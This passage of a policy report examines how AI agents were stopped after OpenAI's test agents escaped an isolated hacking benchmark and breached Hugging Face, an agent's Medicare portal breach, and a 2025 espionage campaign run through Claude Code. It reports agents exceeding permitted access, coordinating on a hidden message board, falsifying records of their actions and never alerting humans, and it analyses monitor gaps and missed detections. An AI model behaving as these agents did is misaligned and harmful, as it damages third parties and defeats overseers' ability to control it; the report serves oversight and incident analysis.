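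### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson from Knight is that operators should be able to stop a system before they know what is wrong with it. A limit on what a system may do in a given time works even if nobody understands the fault, and so does a standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. For the faulty payment agent in the earlier example, a cap of $3,000 an hour would limit the loss as much as stopping the agent after 30 seconds, and automatic stops for agents can build on the same idea. Deployers can also adapt the comparison of orders going in with orders coming out, by checking whether an agent that received one request is sending thousands of messages.

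Restoring an older version of a misbehaving AI agent while it is still acting may make the problem worse, as Knight's attempted repair did.

But markets are much easier to control than most of the places where agents work. Cutting a firm's access to the American exchanges stops its trading there, whereas an agent may act through e-mail, databases and other companies' services, which have no common point where access can be cut. A firm can also add up its exposure in dollars and set a limit, but an agent's deleted records, disclosed secrets and wrong advice have no common scale. A limit on the number of actions would miss the harm from one disclosed document, which may do more damage than a thousand mistaken messages. And no authority can pause every agent for 15 minutes, as the exchanges can pause trading.

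European trading rules apply equally to firms that use AI, although ESMA notes that the rules do not mention AI specifically. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. It also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Knight owned the program, the servers and the account, so it could have stopped SMARS without asking anyone. A company whose agent depends on a rented model and other companies' services may have to secure that ability by contract in advance.

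## Warnings seen by one team and agents run by another: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like Knight, OpenAI could have stopped the harm without asking anyone, because it had built the models, was running and monitoring the test, and controlled the machines. Its staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the agents until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

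The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks began looking for solutions on outside services. Most of this activity came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

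OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

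### Who knew and who could act

The table follows OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Who knew what | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found a message board | The responders and the staff running the test | The responders advised that the test need not stop |
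| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI's security team | They took the service offline and revoked credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's software flagged an intrusion; OpenAI did not know of it | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, over the agents | Hugging Face shut the intruder out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents, source unknown | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
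| 19 July | OpenAI's responders traced a new alert to ExploitGym | OpenAI | They began stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible | Both companies | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The responders of 27 June were in the best position to prevent the intrusion because they had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and worked for the company running that test. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. The purpose of the test may have misled them, because an agent that probes a network during a hacking exercise can appear to be doing its assigned task.

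The response on 5 July was firmer. An internal service had failed late the previous evening because the agents were using it so heavily, and the responders who investigated found the intrusion. They disconnected the service, revoked the agents' credentials, repaired the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. This emergency stop applied to a service the agents had misused, and it lasted only until the repair was finished. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

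OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the first message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. One team had seen an agent using the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it in June, but the people who approved the restart did not know what their colleagues had learned. Perez finds this kind of split in knowledge between separate parties, but here it existed between teams in a single company.

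Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI would probably have repaired the fault and restarted the test, as it did ten days later, and the agents might again have found another way out. Whether a June stop helped would have depended on what OpenAI required before resuming the test. If it had asked why agents meant to be isolated were communicating at all, its staff might have looked beyond the damaged service.

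### Differing accounts of the duration and the detection

Published accounts differ on how long the incident lasted, mainly because they measure different things. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The same timeline covers a longer campaign, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the extract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The extra two days include a first stage in which the agents moved through other companies' systems.

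The incident lasted even longer if measured by how long the agents were free to act. They had unauthorised internet access from 8 July and were attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, a period of more than eleven days. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before OpenAI began the stop.

The accounts of who detected the agents are harder to reconcile. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters then reported (Paganini, 2026) that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. According to CTech, Reuters relied on Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three people familiar with the investigation.

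OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange led OpenAI to realise the two companies were investigating the same incident.

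OpenAI's first statement was therefore misleading, even if every word was accurate. The sentence about its security team came directly after a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, so readers would naturally have concluded that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself. OpenAI's later report supports Reuters on the main point. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise dates OpenAI's discovery to a week after the break-in.

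A smaller disagreement is about when the companies first spoke. CTech, citing Reuters, says they did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July, but OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. OpenAI did so as a worried customer, and there is no sign that either company suspected OpenAI's agents at the time.

### Where the time went

The response delay depends on which harm it is measured from. For the intrusion, a reasonable starting point is 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. The table divides the time from then until OpenAI's stop.

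| Part of the delay | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 11 July, 04:38, to the alert on 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days, 7 hours |
| Tracing and deciding | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
| Executing | From 17:37 on 19 July; new test runs blocked by 20 July; last related model halted on 29 July | Hours for the test, ten days for the models |

Noticing the problem took about 97 per cent of the time before the stop began, whereas at Knight it took almost none. But if OpenAI's delay is counted from late June, it came from the decision not to stop. The alert of 27 June came about a day after the agents had broken into the internal service, and the responders traced it to the right test. If they had paused the test and investigated fully, the July intrusion might not have happened.

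Some of the agents declined to join the attack, but none alerted a human, according to Congressman Greg Casar's summary of the investigation (Casar, 2026).

The agents also did damage during the five and a half hours on 19 July. At 14:43 UTC, while responders were still investigating, the agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

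Carrying out the stop took longer than ending the test. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it halted another version from the family, which it had found since then. A company that already kept the record of running work that Lu proposes could have spent less time searching.

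### Whether the agents were too fast

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' 108-hour campaign, an average of about one every 22 seconds. Knight's faulty program made that many trades in about 12 seconds.

Activity peaked above the average on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for that day, up from 1,135 the day before, or about 320 an hour at the peak. The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

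Even on the busiest day, people had time to intervene. More than eleven hours passed between the first leak of internal data and 16:07 UTC, when an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. The agents then took up to 13 more hours to gain administrator-level control of several groups of servers. Some steps were far too quick for a person to stop. *The agent was cheating on a test*, an analysis by the security vendor Anzenna, describes an agent taking control of two groups of servers within one second. But a responder alerted at the first leak would have had most of a day to act before that takeover.

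People can't be the only monitors, because agents act too fast and produce too much. The agents posted over 500 messages and files an hour to the board, more than any team could read. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its log of the attack and says they did in hours what would normally take days.

The earlier decisions did more than the agents' speed to prevent a timely stop. Before the intrusion on 11 July, OpenAI had two weeks to act on the alert of 27 June and more than five days to act on the discovery of 5 July. The agents' speed on 11 July did not shorten either period. Speed mattered more on 19 July, when OpenAI was already responding and the agents were gaining more access every hour.

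The attack also slowed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, for reasons unrelated to anyone's response. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell significantly, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that was useful for the test. The effect of these runs ending suggests that a fixed limit on how long an agent may run can reduce harm that no monitor has noticed.

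### What Hugging Face could stop by itself

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. To do this, it needed to know only which of its own systems the agents had reached.

This stop was also slow, with the last recovered action coming about 58 hours after the first leak. Hugging Face says its AI-based monitoring connected the signals and identified the intrusion, but according to Anzenna, the system never paged anyone. The intrusion began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

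Finding the source was harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines. By 16 July it knew that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. It published what it knew and reported the incident to law enforcement.

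The agents meanwhile kept running at OpenAI, where from 13 to 19 July they turned to the company's own networks and eventually gained administrator control of a group of research machines. During the wider incident they had also used four accounts on four other outside services, and Hugging Face could not close those accounts. Of the stopping points described earlier, Hugging Face had acted on its own credentials and computers, but it could not reach the program running the agents or the model behind them.

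Hugging Face also could not retrieve what the agents had taken. They had downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and had copied some of it to public locations.

Hugging Face had a clue to the source. When the companies compared notes on 20 July, they found that the name of an OpenAI machine had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face's staff first saw the name. If they saw it before the announcement of 16 July, asking OpenAI about it might have led to a stop several days earlier. Investigators may keep such details private because publishing them can warn an attacker, but they could contact the owner of a suspicious machine confidentially.

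### The 30-minute rule

In June the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Responders paged about the most severe kind of alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot do so conclusively, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The alerts come from software that examines an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging a concern, and pages them at any hour in the most severe cases. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and to end a test if nobody answers the page. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

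The rule would have helped on 19 July if it had applied to that day's alert. Even if OpenAI had taken 30 minutes to notify the responders and another 30 to reach a decision, the pause would have begun at 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the responders could have halted the test quickly, which the new tools are meant to allow.

It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders confirmed the activity behind the alert but did not think it called for a stop. If "false" means only that the activity never happened, the new rule would have required a pause. If it also covers real activity that responders consider harmless, they could still have let the test continue. OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it, and these may matter more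 than the 30-minute limit.

Such a strict rule is easy to apply to a test. No customer depends on the agents' next step, and a halted test can usually be restarted, so the safe state is to have everything off. Stopping mainly delays research. A company whose agents process payments or manage electricity cannot pause them every time an alert goes unresolved for half an hour.

The rule also wouldn't prevent all harm. At the average rate of 11 July, the agents would have performed about 160 actions in 30 minutes and 320 in an hour. Most would have been minor, but a serious one could take only a second. OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown addresses this, although every false alarm from the monitoring software would then halt a test before anyone had checked it.

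### Whether the new monitoring would have warned in time

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. This is plausible because OpenAI already had similar monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, so extending them would have closed an obvious gap. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their chain of thought.

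The evidence does not fully support the claim, because OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident whose details it already knew. For its review of past runs, OpenAI made the software better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It is not clear how much of that improvement went into the monitors now in use. If they benefited from it, their success on this incident is a poor guide to how they would handle a new one, which OpenAI warns may look different.

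Another developer, Anthropic, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The attacks were specially designed, so the figures do not measure how OpenAI's system would perform.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with its claim. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which would have been probing software because the test required it. If 1 per cent of 20,000 agents had each triggered a false alarm, responders would have received 200, and spending half an hour on each would have taken 100 hours. They might then have treated the genuine alert much as their colleagues treated the one in June.

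"More than a day" is also vague. A page 25 hours before the first leak would have come on 10 July, two days after the agents regained internet access. By then they had broken into a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud company. Preventing that break-in would have required a page at least 44 hours before the one at Hugging Face.

A page only notifies someone. The June alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the intrusion, far earlier than the new monitoring would supposedly have alerted them. Another day's notice would have helped only if the responders had acted on it, so OpenAI's claim about its monitors depends on its 30-minute rule.

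Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and automatic graders see. Both statements can be true if the researchers received the records in a different form from those logs, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the underlying logs.

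### What outsiders could check

The METR and Redwood investigation is the main independent evidence, and it was limited. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

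*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, which it reports OpenAI had defined as the relevant period. It does not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation or its planned changes. Public knowledge of the warning in May, the decision on 27 June and the restart on 7 July therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own account. These events matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner.

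On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions, including when it could have halted the incident and what that would have required. They also asked it to publish the logs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, but it did not provide the logs. The Next Web dates the reply to 2 September, while Casar dates it to 31 August.

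On 2 September Casar called the reply insufficient. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He also listed questions OpenAI had not answered, such as how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported. In his letter, he wrote that OpenAI let its tests continue after both the June and July warnings. This is correct for 27 June, but it omits the interruption that followed the discovery of 5 July.

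The logs are likely to contain working attack methods and other companies' credentials, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish them in full. It could remove that material or show the logs to congressional investigators in confidence. This reason does not apply to most of Casar's other questions, which are about dates, numbers and decisions.

Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, but his letter was only a request. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, Axios reported, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

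## Breaches found months later because nobody was watching

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, when it reviewed past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September. An emergency stop in August could not have prevented the breach, because the run had already ended.

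### The Medicare breach

The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into Services Australia's Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept access. The non-public statistics were totals rather than individual records, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

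In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in parliament, which show how long each step took.

| Date (2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent broke into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia | 83 days |
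| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff saw the e-mail | 84 days |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 days |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of the breach | 92 days |

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, explained the second delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They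 wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

The agency checked that inbox once a day. The e-mail arrived early on a Thursday, so a check that afternoon should have found it within about 12 hours, but staff first saw it on Friday afternoon. On Monday, they began testing whether the weakness was real. These delays were much shorter than OpenAI's, but if the agent had still been active, they would have given it another five days.

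### Who could have noticed

OpenAI was in the best position to notice the breach, since it ran the agent and held the logs, and it could have halted the run. The logs evidently contained enough information to detect the breach, because a later search of them revealed it. But that search covered billions of runs, and OpenAI began it only after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so it might never have looked without that attack.

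The agent's task also made the breach easy to miss. An agent researching medical spending is supposed to visit health statistics websites, so a monitor that only listed the sites the agent contacted would have shown nothing unusual. The warning sign was that the agent kept going after a site refused its request.

Services Australia could also have noticed the breach by watching its own portal. Its security operations centre works around the clock, but Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written. The staff on duty can respond only to activity that a person or a system brings to their attention. Kwon also urged Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. Better protection would help against anybody's agents, but a website's owner, like Hugging Face, can only block an agent from its site.

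The government's review has added little to the public record on this point. The Prime Minister's department carried it out with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Defence Minister Richard Marles as saying the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". His claim is hard to reconcile with the agency learning of the breach from an e-mail, and outsiders cannot check it against the findings. There may be good national security reasons to withhold parts of the report, but they do not seem to apply to who was watching the portal in June.

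The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The comparable delay in the Medicare case was 83 days if the 48 hours began with the breach, or 29 days if they began when OpenAI noticed it. Either would be a large improvement, though this is a single case and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI. The alarm also did not stop the agent from getting in.

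### When a run ends before anyone notices

The earlier harm formula assumes that an agent keeps running until someone stops it. If it would finish by itself after a time *D*, the formula becomes

*H* = *r* × min(*T*, *D*) + *R*

where min(*T*, *D*) is the shorter of the response delay and the length of the run. Take the faulty payment agent that loses $6,000 a minute, and suppose its job ends after 20 minutes. It loses $120,000 whether the stop would have come after 30 minutes or after 54 days. Cutting the delay from 54 days to one day saves nothing on that run, and neither does a faster button. The saving begins only when the delay falls below 20 minutes.

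Noticing a breach after it has finished is still useful, because the website's owner can repair the weakness before someone else finds it and the developer can change or suspend similar runs. If a developer's agents cause one breach a week and nobody notices for 54 days, seven or eight breaches will happen in that time. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

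An alert on 19 June would have reached OpenAI eight days before its responders decided that the ExploitGym test did not need to stop, and 22 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The responders might have taken the later alert more seriously if they had known that another agent had just broken into a government website. This is far from certain, because testing had also continued after the warning in May.

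### Four ways for an agent to go unwatched

People often say that nobody was watching a system, but this can mean at least four things, and each needs a different remedy.

| Condition | Who may still discover the harm | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs | The people harmed | A small firm's agent that keeps no record of its actions | Record what the agent does |
| Logs nobody reads | Anyone who searches them later | OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach | Have software check the logs as they arrive |
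| Alerts nobody owns | Whoever happens to see the alert | Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails | Name a person who must respond, and a deadline |
| A contractor who watches for something else | The developer, if it obtains the logs | A testing firm that checks only how many tasks a model completes | Put the duty to watch for other harm in the contract |

Without logs, even a thorough search months later finds nothing. The victim may notice missing money or altered files but will struggle to show which agent was responsible. A deployer that suspects one of its own agents but can't tell which may have to halt all of them.

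Keeping more logs does not help a company that does not read the ones it has, and better detection software does not help if nobody is responsible for reading its alerts. Services Australia had a milder form of this problem. Its inbox had an owner, but the agency had arranged for someone to check it once a day, which suits reports of weaknesses better than reports of a break-in. On that schedule, a message waits 12 hours on average, even if no check is missed.

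Breaches are harder to notice and stop when an outside contractor runs the test, because the contractor may hold the logs and be the only party able to halt the test quickly. Suppose a developer hires a firm to measure how well a model can attack a simulated network. The firm's staff watch whether the model completes its tasks. If a mistake in the set-up connects the model to real computers, the staff may see a successful attack on one of them as just a good result. The developer, which would care most about the mistake, might see only the final scores.

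On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident became public about three months or more after it happened. Staff who believe a test is simulated have little reason to ask whether its targets are real, so someone outside the test needs to check its connections.

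Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had also reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no breach of Australian government systems. That is some reassurance, but a search this large has to rely on software, which finds only what it can recognise. In the trial described earlier, Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks every time. The company may have used different tools for the review, and its result would be easier to judge if it published how many known breaches those tools could find.

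OpenAI now lets outsiders examine some of its monitoring. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This work is valuable, but an agent that breaks into a website to finish its assigned research may not be working covertly against anyone. An assessor focused on subversion could see such a breach and reasonably treat it as outside the assignment. The agreements will help more with ordinary breaches if each assessor must also report whatever else it finds.

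### Agents in ordinary use

Tests usually end, but an agent in a business may run until somebody switches it off. In the formula, *D* is then very long, and each day of delay adds to the harm. An agent that overpays suppliers by $20 a day loses about $1,080 in 54 days and $7,300 in a year. No single payment would alarm anyone, and a small firm may have no one assigned to check them.

Abandoned agents are a related problem. An employee sets up an agent to answer e-mail or reorder stock, then changes jobs, and the agent keeps running with the employee's access. It may produce logs and even alerts, but they go to someone who has left. Credentials that expire unless a person renews them would eventually cut off such an agent, even if nobody noticed it was still running.

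A firm that runs all of its own agents can at least stop them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer processes claims internally. In the second, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. At each successive tier, the deployer can apply fewer of the controls itself.

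The same division affects who can notice harm. The insurer can compare the claims entering its system with the payments leaving it. In a marketplace, each firm sees its own agent's actions but may not see that several agents together are driving up a price, so the marketplace operator has to watch for it. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can see all the agents' activity.

When a firm runs a model privately, the developer can no longer monitor its use. If the firm rents the model through the developer's service, the developer receives each request and can look for signs of misuse, although it may not learn what the agent did in the firm's systems. If the firm instead runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines, the developer receives nothing. The firm then holds the only logs, and a breach goes unnoticed unless the firm or the victims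 detect it.

### Reporting duties start too late

Australia's main response has been to plan compulsory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that reporting breaches to the government is currently voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It also suggested exploring protections for companies and others that disclose incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, but the deadline for reports is not yet clear.

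Such a reporting duty would have addressed the 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach, but not the 54 days before that, if the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident. On its own, the duty could even reward a company for watching its agents less closely, because it would notice fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

Other parts of the plan could correct this. The government is considering duties to maintain security controls throughout development and to allow independent evaluation. The review also proposed exploring a criminal offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harmful conduct by its model. If regulators or courts counted reading a test's logs as a reasonable step, a company could no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know what had happened. Perez similarly proposes that supervising authorities and independent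 evaluators should have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must be based. But none of these measures would let a developer see what an agent is doing on someone else's machines.

### The cost of watching

Continuous monitoring is expensive at the scale of a large developer. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for possible incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors. The review of its tests goes back to November 2025. If the work takes two months, it will cost about $30 million, or about $90,000 per day of records over the eleven months covered.

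This is a fair objection to reading every log, but it does not justify reading them late. Software needs roughly the same computing power to examine a log on the day of the run as two months later, so a company saves money by waiting only if it never reads most of its logs. A check the next morning would not have stopped the Medicare agent while it was acting, but it could have cut the 54 days to one.

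Developers can use less computing by reading a random sample of runs. If a developer thoroughly reads 1 per cent of its runs, it has only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single breach. Its chance of catching at least one of 100 breaches in separate runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With a 3 per cent sample, that rises to about 95 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring problem, but it is a poor way to find one serious event. Developers can improve the odds with simple rules that pick out riskier runs, such as those in which an agent keeps trying after a website refuses it. Many of these runs will be harmless, so the rules will produce some of the false alarms discussed earlier.

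A small firm's agents may produce only a few pages of logs a day, which software can check at little cost. Small firms are shorter of people who understand an alert and have time to act on it. An outside monitoring service can supply such a person, but the contract has to specify which harms the service looks for and whether it may halt the agent on its own authority.

### Privacy

Monitoring also means that a person or program reads what an agent handles, which in an office can include employees' e-mails, customers' complaints and confidential contracts. This privacy objection hardly applies to a developer's internal tests, which need not contain customers' private information. OpenAI could have read the Medicare agent's log on the first day without intruding on a user.

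The objection is much stronger in ordinary use, but there are several ways to answer part of it. Software can check an agent's actions without examining the text, for example by counting its payments or listing the accounts it opens, so people need to read only the cases it flags. This would catch many wrongful payments made at once but could miss one confidential document sent to the wrong person.

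A company can also delete its logs after a fixed period, but it may then lose evidence of breaches it hasn't found yet. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, those of the Medicare run would have been gone more than three weeks before the review found it. Reading logs soon after they are recorded makes early deletion less risky, which gives a company that cares about privacy another reason to do it. The company could also delete the text early and keep a bare record of actions for longer.

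Having the deployer do the monitoring is often the least intrusive arrangement, since it already holds the data. But the developer then cannot see patterns across customers, such as the same fault appearing in hundreds of firms at once. It also has to rely on the deployer to want the harm found.

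## When the user intends the harm: the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a customer was using its AI model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The customer was the deployer and wanted the intrusions to succeed, so it had no reason to stop the system or report it. Anthropic concluded that the customer was a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and labelled it GTG-1002.

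### What Anthropic reported

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of an intrusion. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to begin an intrusion and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The model reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. These mistakes held the group back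 because the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. The report does not give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long Anthropic took to respond.

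Ten days is long compared with the duration of such attacks. In cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a single intrusion could take two to three hours, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). At three hours each, an operator working without a break could complete 80 intrusions in ten days. GTG-1002 achieved far fewer, and Anthropic closed some accounts before the ten days ended. Still, a stop that takes this long mainly protects organisations the attacker has not yet reached.

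### Doubts about the evidence

Outside experts disputed how much the model had done by itself, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and advocate of open models, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get such models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack.

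Others complained about what Anthropic had left out. It published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems). According to Digitpatrox, it also did not answer the news site BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

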